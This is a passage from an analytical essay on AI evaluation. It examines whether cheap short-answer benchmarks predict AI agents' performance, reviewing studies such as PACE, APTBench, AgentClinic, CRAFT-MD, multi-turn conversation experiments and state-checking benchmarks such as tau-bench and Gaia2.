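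But scores on two tests can be almost unrelated even when one factor dominates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short programs, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that besides general capability there was a second, much smaller component, called Claudiness after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high on it seemed to be good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The component was only borderline significant. If it is real, two models with the same general capability can differ in how well they do agent tasks, and an average of exam scores would not show the difference.

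### Predicting agent scores from 100 cheap items

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) make the best case so far for a cheap substitute for agent benchmarks. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software repair tasks, costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 in total. Most of the exam items they considered cost less than two cents each.

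They had scores for 14 recent models on four agent benchmarks. One was GAIA, and the other three were tests of software work: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal, in which the bug reports include images, and SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose a reported bug. The same 14 models also took 19 non-agentic benchmarks with a total of 44,238 items. For each agent benchmark, PACE then works as follows:

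1. It computes how strongly success on each item correlates with the agent score across models. Only the size of the correlation counts, so an item that good agents tend to get wrong is as eligible as one they tend to get right.
2. It selects 100 items. Some have the strongest correlations with the agent score. Others also have high leverage, which means that they contribute a lot to the main patterns in the whole pool of results.
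3. It fits a regression that predicts the agent score as a weighted sum of a model's results on the selected items. Because the agent scores are themselves noisy, the fitting uses 300 resampled versions of them.

To predict how a new model will do as an agent, a developer runs only the 100 items.

With so many items and so few models, some items will appear to predict agent scores just by chance. Suppose six of 13 models get an item wrong. There are 1,716 possible groups of six, so even an item unrelated to agent performance has a 1 in 1,716 chance of being missed by exactly the six models with the lowest agent scores. In a pool of 44,238 such items, about 26 would fit this pattern by chance.

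Song and colleagues therefore used leave-one-out testing. They set one model aside, selected the items and fitted the regression with the other 13, predicted the missing model's agent score, and repeated this for all 14 models. This precaution matters because Lasso, a standard method that chooses items and weights together, was much less accurate for the left-out models than for the models used for fitting. Its mean error was 5.7 percentage points for the left-out models, compared with 0.5 for the others, and its rank correlation for the left-out models was only 0.46.

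PACE did much better on left-out models:

| Agent benchmark | Mean error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These results are good, particularly because all 14 models were strong and recent, and scores are harder to predict when models are close in ability. Running a random part of the agent benchmark itself predicted scores equally well but cost about a hundred times as much. A developer choosing which of twenty training checkpoints to put through a full agent evaluation could reasonably use PACE to narrow the list.

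The mean error is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' agent scores were fairly close together. One of the Lasso settings that Song and colleagues tried had a mean error of only 7.5 points despite a rank correlation of 0.00. PACE's error was roughly half that. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the lowest correlation, and PACE put about one pair of models in five in the wrong order there. Part of this is due to sampling error in the benchmark scores, since an agent that solves 75% of 500 tasks has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

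The paper gives no error bars. The approximation above gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.89 for a correlation of 0.67 across 14 models. The result for SWE-bench Verified also depended on the method, falling to 0.39 without the resampling. Song and colleagues chose some settings by testing on held-out models, and if they used the same models for the reported results, the figures are somewhat too high.

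PACE also provides only limited evidence about short answers. Its pool contains ordinary exams such as MMLU and GPQA, but also items that require a model to write a working program or a correct tool call. These items count as "non-agentic" because the model responds once, without an environment, so the category is broader than short answers. The agent tests cover a narrow range. Three involve code, the fourth is itself scored on short answers, and the agents ran in one scaffold, OpenHands. PACE provides no evidence about tasks such as booking appointments or changing customers' records.

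PACE also can't fully replace agent tests, because its regression has to be fitted to agent scores. Someone has to run about a dozen models on a new agent benchmark before PACE can predict scores for it. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models unlike the original 14, and recommend refreshing the set from time to time.

### Studies that found weak correlations

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about standard exams. They wanted to know whether developers could spot a promising agent early in training, so they compared the exam scores of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools, with the agent scores of the finished versions. The exams included MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (in which agents work at a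 command line) and the retail and airline parts of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench.

Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but were up to 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 did similarly well at repairing software, even though GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K and the other two scored above 92.

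The study is good evidence that a base model's MMLU score is a poor way to choose among strong candidates, but it doesn't show that better exam results make worse agents. It compared at most 12 models, with some scores missing, and most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores fell between 80 and 90, so restriction of range was severe. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of eight models would still find a negative one about a quarter of the time. The negative correlations are not independent evidence, because they come from the same few models. Some of the mismatch between exam and agent scores may also have arisen after the exams, since developers differ in how much agent training they add to a base model. The study is therefore weaker evidence about exams given to the finished models.

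Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested whether models that read long documents well also make better agents. This skill could matter because agents accumulate long histories of messages and tool results. They compared ten models' scores on three long-document tests with their scores on General AgentBench, the team's collection of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. They report weak correlations, except for a moderate one between a test of tracking references through long texts and the reasoning tasks, which involve computing with facts from long documents.

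Their statistic doesn't quite answer the question, however. For each pair of models, they took the absolute difference in scores on each test and correlated those differences. If model A beats model B by ten points on the reading tests, a ten-point win for A as an agent counts the same as a ten-point loss, although the win supports the prediction and the loss contradicts it.

An ordinary rank correlation, calculated from the average scores in the paper, is about 0.37. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.81. The paper also reports scores on the same agent tasks when each agent received only the tools meant for that kind of task, instead of tools from every domain at once. Those scores give a rank correlation of about 0.7. Much of the change comes from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average on the long-document tests but whose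 score on the reasoning tasks fell from 61% to 24% when the extra tools were present. Ten models are too few to be sure of the difference between the two correlations, but it suggests that how well an exam predicts agent performance can depend on the agent's setup.

### Multiple-choice questions about agents' decisions

Short-answer benchmarks might predict agents' performance better if their questions came from agents' work. To build APTBench, Qin and colleagues turned records of successful work into nearly 6,000 questions that a base model can answer. In one type of question, the model sees the first steps of a software repair and chooses the plan that should come next. The wrong options are plans from later in the same repair, so they are sensible but premature. In another type, the model writes the next command, and a program checks for an exact match.

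Scores on these questions correlated positively with SWE-bench Verified scores, and much more strongly than MMLU, GSM8K or EvalPlus scores did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because several models in the earlier analysis had no public base version and had to be left out. Some of the questions also came from SWE-bench Lite, which has the same kind of repairs as SWE-bench Verified. Scores for individual models could also be badly misleading. The base version of GLM-4.5 got none of the next commands in the repair tasks right, although the finished model was among the best on SWE-bench Verified.

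*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to models that work with images. It contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 datasets, divided equally among web use, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. A question might show a screenshot and ask where the agent should click next. Only about 22% of the candidate questions passed checking. One rejected question asked for the next step in deleting a Lyft account on a phone. The answer key listed opening the Lyft app directly as correct, but opening the list of apps first would also have worked. Only one of these routes can be marked correct in a multiple-choice question, even though both could succeed in an interactive test.

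Gupta and colleagues tested whether the questions predict behaviour using SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, scores on the spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld's track for physical tasks. The sample is small, and the interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.97, but this is still strong evidence that a model's answers to questions about situations in which an agent must act can tell us a good deal about its ability to act.

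But the result applies only to the 200 spatial planning questions. The other four kinds of question correlated less with SpatialWorld, so the paper describes AgentVQA too broadly as a reliable way to rank agents. The best model also varied by domain. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol led on web use but was more than ten points behind Gemini 3.7 Flash on spatial planning.

Gupta and colleagues contrast this result with general exams. Scores on AgentVQA's full set of 1,000 questions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, and 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, an exam that combines images and text. They conclude that general exams don't reliably predict how well a model will act. But these figures compare question sets with each other, and none of the sets involves an agent acting. Suppose the same models had produced correlations of 0.895 between AgentVQA and SpatialWorld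 and 0.59 between AgentVQA and GPQA-Diamond. The correlation between GPQA-Diamond and SpatialWorld could then be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.89, so the science questions might predict scores on the interactive test nearly as well as AgentVQA does, or hardly at all. Testing the 12 SpatialWorld models on GPQA-Diamond would show which is the case.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Questions | Agent test | Models | Correlation |
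|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 100 items chosen to predict each agent test | GAIA and three coding tests | 14 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Qin and colleagues | Whole exams, taken by base models | Software repair, command line, customer service | Up to 12 | Weak, mostly negative |
| Li and colleagues | Long-document tests | Search, coding, reasoning and tool use | 10 | Weak; about 0.37 from the average scores |
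| Gupta and colleagues | Spatial planning questions | Physical tasks in simulation | 12 | 0.895 |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Much of the gap between PACE and the standard exams in APTBench probably comes from the choice of items. If every strong model answers a question correctly, the question can't help to rank them, and much of MMLU now consists of such questions. In a whole exam, thousands of uninformative items outnumber the few informative ones, so the scores bunch together. PACE keeps only items on which the models differ in a useful way. An exam whose overall score correlates weakly with agent performance can therefore still contain questions that help to predict it.

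The results also depend on which models are compared. Song and colleagues tested the same finished models on both kinds of benchmark, while Qin and colleagues compared models before and after an important stage of training. The lower correlations for AgentVQA's other domains suggest that the subject of the questions matters too, though the success of PACE shows that similar content isn't always necessary.

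When models differ widely in ability, scores on almost any reputable exam roughly indicate which ones make better agents. Comparing leading models requires carefully chosen questions, and even those put some pairs in the wrong order. None of these studies has shown that published scores on an ordinary exam can reliably identify which of two leading models is better at work that involves tools.

### Predicting a score without measuring the ability

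The items that PACE selected often don't resemble the work they predict. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of text and code, yet 63 of the 100 items selected for it came from VisualWebBench, a set of questions about images of web pages, and VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles. Only seven of the 100 involved writing code. None of the items for SWT-Bench involved code. More than half were planning problems from PlanBench and the rest were questions about images, but predictions based on them put 90% of model pairs in the right order.

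Song and colleagues attribute the selection of picture puzzles for a text-only software repair benchmark to the fact that the puzzles separate leading models sharply, whereas most of the models can already handle the coding items. For this case, that is more plausible than their suggestion that the selected items reveal which skills each agent benchmark demands. The weights don't identify those skills either, because with 100 items and 14 models, many different sets of weights would fit equally well. Like the employer's block test, the items can be useful without having construct validity as a measure of the work.

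At most three of the 100 items selected for each of the four agent benchmarks tested error recovery. PACE can still predict agent scores if models that solve puzzles well also tend to recover well from errors, as may have been true of the 14 models studied. But two models that gave identical answers to the 100 items would get identical predictions, even if one repaired most of its mistakes and the other repaired none. Those two models could perform very differently on a long task.

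A proxy also has the same gaps as the test it predicts. Suppose GAIA scores had a correlation of 0.7 with success on a company's own errands. PACE has a correlation of 0.79 with GAIA, so if it had no other connection with the errands, its correlation with them would be about 0.55 (0.79 × 0.7). Even a perfect prediction of an agent's GAIA score wouldn't show whether the agent makes duplicate bookings, because GAIA doesn't test for them.

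Puzzle scores predict agent scores even less reliably once developers train for the puzzles. The two scores rise together across models partly because developers with more data and computing power improve both, but training a model on the puzzles alone can raise its puzzle score without raising its agent score. Suppose each of PACE's 100 items adds half a point to the predicted agent score. Training a model on the items until it answers 20 more of them correctly would raise the prediction by ten points, though the agent may be no better. The agent might improve if practising planning problems made the model better at planning in general, but not if the model only memorised the 100 answers.

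Song and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest replacing the items periodically, keeping them private, or drawing a fresh selection for each evaluation. These measures make it harder to memorise particular items, but they don't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar puzzles, which would weaken the relationship for the whole pool.

The relationship can also shift when nobody is trying to game the test. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher on their software questions than SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size and design. They attribute such gaps to training data chosen for agent work. If a developer trains a model on a lot of this data, it can become a much better agent without improving on picture puzzles. A regression fitted to earlier models would then underestimate its agent performance, and the developer would find out only by running the agent tests.

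## Experiments that change the format and keep the problem

Correlations across models can't explain why a model that does well in exams is a poor agent, because models differ in many ways at once. An experiment can give one model the same problem twice, first as a complete question and then as an interaction in which it has to obtain the facts or put them together over several messages. A lower score in the second format suggests that something about the interaction made the problem harder. However, most of these experiments also changed things other than the format.

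### Exam questions as consultations

MedQA is a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient's history, symptoms and test results in one paragraph and offers a list of possible answers. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned 215 of these questions into consultations. The model under test plays the doctor and has to ask for the facts. A second language model plays the patient, a third reports the results of any test the doctor orders, and a fourth compares the diagnosis with the correct answer. The doctor gets 20 exchanges before it must name a disease.

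Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62% of the cases correctly, GPT-4 52%, Llama 3 70B 19%, and Llama 2 70B under 5%. Schmidgall and colleagues report that accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions. They also found that MedQA scores only weakly predicted consultation scores across seven models.

The consultations also took away the answer options, so the drop is not all due to interaction. Accuracy also depended heavily on how many exchanges the test allowed. With ten instead of 20, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which scored 37%. The doctor could not always get the facts by asking, either. A clinician who reviewed the dialogues noticed that the model reporting test results had left out some blood-clotting measurements.

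Another experiment in the same paper makes a much smaller change to the format. In 120 cases that depend on a medical image, the doctor either received the image at the start or had to request it. All four models scored about two points lower when the doctor had to request it (35.4% instead of 37.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). With 120 cases, each difference is weak evidence by itself, but together they suggest that having to ask for one obviously relevant item lowers scores only slightly.

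Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, separated more of the changes. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, uses 2,000 written cases and presents each one in four ways, with and without answer options. These are GPT-4's scores:

| What GPT-4 receives | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with a simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
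| The patient's first description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4's score fell 19 points when a conversation replaced the written case, and 33 points when the answer options were removed from the written case. If a study makes both changes, attributing the whole drop to interaction, as a quick reader of AgentClinic might, would greatly overstate the effect of interaction. Some of the 33-point drop comes from faulty questions, because some cases fit more than one disease without the options.

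A summary contains only what came out in the conversation, but presents it in one paragraph like the original case. Summaries restored only about four of the 19 points GPT-4 had lost, which suggests that combining facts scattered over many messages was not its main difficulty. The other 15 points must have been lost because some facts never came up, or because the patient used everyday words instead of medical terms. The missing facts were probably important, since dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of them, and Mistral-v2-7b in only 9%. The simulated patient almost always answered accurately when the written case covered the question.

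The answer options also obscure how much asking follow-up questions helps. Asking them raised GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 63% with options, but doubled it from 13% to 26% without them.

In one comparison between model versions, exam gains only partly carried over to conversations. From version 1 to version 2 of Mistral-7b, accuracy on written cases with options rose by almost 20 points, and accuracy in conversations with options rose by about half as much. Without options, the newer version did five points better on written cases and slightly worse in conversations. Anyone who chose between the two by their multiple-choice scores would have overestimated how much better the newer version was at interviewing.

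*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the CRAFT-MD comparison with neurosurgery board questions, and accuracy again fell in conversation. But all the models in the two larger studies date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how much accuracy current models would lose.

### One instruction in several messages

In the medical studies, a model can fail because it never asks for an important fact. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by using a simulated user that reveals everything by the end of the conversation, one piece at a time.

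One of their problems comes from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. (Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.) In the split version that Laban and colleagues give, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his rate, his target and the melting. The experiment covers about 600 instructions of six kinds, including programming, database queries and calls to software tools, and compares three formats:

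- The full format gives the original instruction in one message.
- The concatenated format gives the reworded pieces as a list in one message.
- The split format, which the paper calls "sharded", reveals at most one piece per message.

Across 15 models, scores in the concatenated format averaged 95% of those in the full format, so rewording lowered them only slightly. Scores in the split format were 39% lower than in the full format, and every model did worse, including the strongest. On the tool-call task, where a typical request is for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% in both single-message formats and 36% when the request came in pieces.

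The scoring favours the split format, because a model may attempt an answer after every message and gets credit for its best one. Real agents don't have that advantage. If an agent creates the playlist before the user has finished explaining, a better attempt later may not undo that write action.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per format. In the split format, a model's better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. So the models could usually still do the task, but much less reliably. They tended to propose a full solution early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and keep those assumptions when the real details arrived. Warning the model that the request would come in pieces improved scores by about 1%.

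Two further conditions help to locate the damage. In one, the split conversation ends with a message that restates every piece and gives the model another try. Averaged over four tasks, the scores were as follows:

| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Reworded pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Split conversation, then all pieces restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |
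| Split conversation only | 59.1 | 50.4 |

Rewording accounts for only two of the 34 points GPT-4o lost. After the restatement, the model had the same facts in the same words as in the concatenated format, plus the earlier conversation, but scored 14 points lower. This gap is the clearest evidence in the study that a model's own conversation history can lower its score. In the other condition, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with each new one, which raised GPT-4o's score only from 59 to 65.

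### Has the gap closed?

Some models now lose less accuracy on some tasks when the format changes. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models in early 2026, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a related skill, requesting the facts missing from an arithmetic problem. GPT-5-mini did equally well whether it requested them in a single turn or over several, and Gemini-3-Flash changed little, but two Qwen3 models lost accuracy on the more complex problems.

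Training can remove most of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models without special training lost at least 31% on split mathematics problems, and a training method aimed at this weakness recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. The smallest model lost some of its ability to solve problems given in a single message. This complicates the use of exam scores, because two models with equal scores on complete questions may differ greatly in conversation depending on whether their developers trained for it.

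Some systems even do better when the information arrives in pieces. *SCB* (2026), which tests models that listen and speak, found that GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% with the pieces spread over turns, which was better than its 70.0% with the full question but worse than its 81.6% with the same pieces in one message. The best system on full questions, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 85% to 55%, well behind GPT-4o Realtime.

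Computer-use agents can also benefit from several turns. *ChainWorld* (2026) joined separate desktop tasks into long chains and either listed them all at the start or revealed them one at a time. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains when the tasks came one at a time, though no model completed more than 31% in either format. The two formats also let agents divide their step budget differently, which may account for some of the gain. The contrast with Laban's study still makes sense, because each ChainWorld message contains a whole task and the agent can start work without guessing. Several turns may do little harm unless the early ones lead a model to act on an incomplete request.

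### Questions that require a question

In Laban's experiment, a model that waits will get everything it needs. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests search agents that have to ask. To write each of the 210 questions, an annotator picked an obscure target and a more famous thing that resembles it, then described only what the two have in common. The annotator put the details that distinguish the target in a context hidden from the agent. The agent can search the web, question a simulated user who has read the context, or give its answer. The user replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The correct answer to each question is one or two words long.

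The best of 17 models, GPT-5, got 13.7% right. With the hidden context in front of it, it got 67.9%. Four conditions show where the difference arises:

| What the model can use | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Search and questions to the user | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Questions to the user only | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| The full context | 67.9% | 59.1% |

Both models did worse when they could search as well as ask than when they could only ask. None of the eight models that Deng and colleagues tested in both conditions did better with search added. A search engine can't show which of two things the user has in mind, but an agent that has one can search instead of asking. GLM-4.5, for example, asked a question in only 0.25% of its turns when it could also search, and its accuracy was half what it was with questions alone.

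Deng and colleagues then required agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. With a minimum of eight, GPT-5 scored 40%, at least double its starting score (which the paper gives as 14% in one place and 20% in another). Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less, probably because it failed for different reasons. In the records of failed runs, about 70% of GPT-5's failures came from answering after too few questions, which a minimum can fix. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed by settling on the wrong candidate after it had already asked and searched, and requiring more questions doesn't fix that if the agent asks the wrong ones.

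Yes-or-no replies carry little information, which accounts for part of the gap. When the user could reply freely, GPT-5's score rose to 25.7%, but most of the gap remained. The questions are also harder than ordinary vague requests, because their writers deliberately chose obscure targets and revised any question that two of three test models could answer without asking the user anything.

InteractComp shows that a short answer can be enough to score an interactive task if the agent is unlikely to get the answer without acting, as with the clinic's booking code. GPT-5 got 9.5% right when it couldn't ask questions, so at a total score of 13.7%, most of its right answers could have come without useful questions. At a total score of 40%, no more than about a quarter could have. The test therefore gives better evidence about agents that do well on it than about agents that do badly.

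Deng and colleagues also report that scores on BrowseComp, whose questions are complete from the start, rose from 10% to 70% in 15 months, while InteractComp scores stayed between 6% and 14%. The newest models they tested are from 2025, but the comparison is still a useful warning for anyone reading BrowseComp scores, because models improved greatly at searching and hardly at all at noticing that a request was ambiguous.

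### Errors that stay in the conversation

Agents can fail at long tasks even when they don't need to ask questions or plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and the plan was fixed, so the researchers could lengthen the task without making any step harder.

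Models that were nearly perfect on a single turn still made mistakes in long runs, and larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones. Accuracy per turn also declined as the run went on. The decline could have been due only to the conversation getting longer, so Sinha and colleagues altered the history to contain more or fewer wrong results and measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models made more errors when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not eliminate this effect, but letting the model reason before each answer largely did.

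This contradicts the assumption, used in the earlier calculation of how errors accumulate, that every step has the same chance of failing. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps until its first error and 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps it will make about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. The extra errors all come after the first one, so a test of isolated steps would miss them.

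Self-conditioning may also partly explain why GPT-4o did worse than expected after Laban's user had restated everything, since the model's own wrong attempts were still in the conversation. But the evidence on reasoning is mixed, because the two reasoning models in Laban's study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Reasoning may keep a model from copying its own arithmetic mistakes but not from making assumptions about what a user wants.

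### From grid puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI tests began as static puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces these with turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, scores agents on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need.

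Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In replays, the models often saw correctly what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own method for managing long conversations. In the second scaffold and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

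The move from grids to games changes the puzzles as well as the format, so the early gap can't tell us how much harder interaction makes a given problem. The two scaffolds make a better experiment, because the model and the games stay the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
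| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the conversation when it gets long. At low effort, the model scores 80 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold. A low score in an interactive test can therefore be mostly due to how the software limits the model's memory. A short-answer exam wouldn't reveal this effect, because a model that answers once has nothing to carry forward.

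ARC Prize doesn't claim that these scores apply to ordinary work. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and a wrong move wastes some of the player's actions. In ordinary work, a mistake can affect other people, such as when an error in someone's calendar annoys a friend.

### What a clean comparison needs

An objection to all these experiments is that an interaction also changes the information the model has, the length of the text, and the wording of the request. If a model fails a consultation because the patient's rash never came up, the failure isn't evidence that it can't reason about rashes.

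The objection is right about reasoning, but an agent's job includes finding out about the rash. If the simulated patient would have mentioned it when asked, the agent's failure to ask should count against its score. If the patient would have withheld it, the test is at fault. Evaluators therefore need to know which facts the agent could have obtained, as well as which ones it did.

Simulated users vary a lot in how many of their needs they mention. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) had language models play travellers, including a planner who says little. With GPT-6 Luna in that role, the planner mentioned 8.6% of the needs it was supposed to have. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it mentioned 67.1%, and the persona lowered the score of Claude Opus 5.5, the only assistant tested, by 14.8 points. Both models had the same instructions for the role, but the assistant faced a different task with each.

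Wording and extra attempts need controls of their own. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before answering, splits the total loss into two parts:

*P*<sub>full</sub> − *P*<sub>split</sub> = (*P*<sub>full</sub> − *P*<sub>concat</sub>) + (*P*<sub>concat</sub> − *P*<sub>split</sub>),

where *P* is the average score in each format. The first part comes from rewording the question and the second from spreading it over turns. With document search, spreading the question out partly made up for the rewording, because the system searched again at every turn and so had more chances to find the right passage. Without search, spreading it out cost 1.5 points. A study that reported only the total would have missed that two effects were pulling in opposite directions.

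Comparing early and late requests in one conversation cannot replace these controls. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the LLM judge that graded them could not see the tool results from earlier in the conversation. *ToolTurns* warns that the drop does not isolate the effect of the conversation.

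No single study here controls everything, but together they contain most of the parts of an experiment that would. For the dental errand, an evaluator could give one copy of an agent the whole request with the calendar and free times attached, and a second copy the same facts in the exact words the simulated user will use. A third copy would have to ask the user and open the calendar itself, with the same tools, the same scaffold and one final answer. A fourth would receive a summary of whatever the third had found out. The experiment would need many repetitions, since Laban's results show how much runs can differ. If the fourth copy picks the right appointment where the third did not, the third had the facts and mishandled them. If both fail and the user was willing to share the facts, the third didn't ask for what it needed.

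## Tests that check what the agent changed

That kind of experiment would still check only the agent's answer. To find out whether the agent can also book the appointment, testers have to let it make the booking and then check the clinic's records. State-scored benchmarks do this with simulated shops, phones and offices. Their designers have to decide in advance which final states, or which changes, count as correct.

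### Comparing whole databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) requires a customer service agent for a shop or an airline to leave the company's database exactly as it should be. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database, and it talks with a customer played by GPT-4. The shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's fifteen tools there can change the data.

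In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The test works like this:

1. The benchmark stores the one write action that a correct run needs, which is to return the bottle and refund Mei's credit card. Applying this action to the original database gives the goal database.
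2. The simulated customer makes the request in its own words. The agent asks questions, looks up records and acts, and it can read as much as it likes.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the goal database. Any difference fails the run.
4. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts that Mei wanted to know. The run passes only if both checks succeed.

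The last step is a short-answer test. An agent that quotes both amounts correctly but exchanges the furniture passes this step and fails the database comparison. An agent that returns the bottle without mentioning the amounts fails this step but passes the comparison.

Comparing whole databases catches unexpected side effects, but it works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer's instructions left out the payment method, two good agents could end with different databases, and at least one would fail. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining every task the model rarely or never solved.

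The comparison also misses mistakes that don't affect the database. The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a return, but an agent that skips this step can still pass.

### Checking particular changes

AppWorld, also from 2024, has simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training teams of small models, AppWorld's 750 tasks typically require about 50 lines of code and ten calls to the apps. When the agent stops, a program checks the final database against several hand-written assertions, all of which must hold.

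An assertion can require a change, such as a payment of $20 to a flatmate, or rule one out, such as a payment to anyone else. Assertions make it easier to score tasks with several acceptable outcomes, because they can leave out details that don't matter. But the grader misses any side effect that the assertions don't cover.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, check the agent's write actions. Gaia2 takes place on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. For each scenario, a human annotator recorded the write actions that a correct run needs. A program called a verifier then compares the agent's write actions with the annotator's:

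- **Content.** The agent must use the same write tools the same number of times. Fields such as contact IDs must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email.
- **Order.** If one action depends on another, it must come later. Independent actions can come in any order.
- **Timing.** If the request sets a time, the agent must act within a certain window around it.
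- **Completeness.** Every action that the annotator recorded must have a match.

Read actions don't affect the result, so the agent can browse the phone as much as it likes.

To test the verifier, Froger and colleagues compared its verdicts on 450 runs with human labels. They did the same for an LLM judge working alone:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of the runs it passed that were successes | Share of successes that it passed |
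|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

An agreement of 0.72 is too low. The three figures for the LLM judge together imply that only about 31% of the runs succeeded, so a grader that failed every run would have agreed with people about 69% of the time. Nearly half of the runs that the judge passed were failures. Gaia2's verifier also uses a language model, but only for the parts of an action that a program can't compare.

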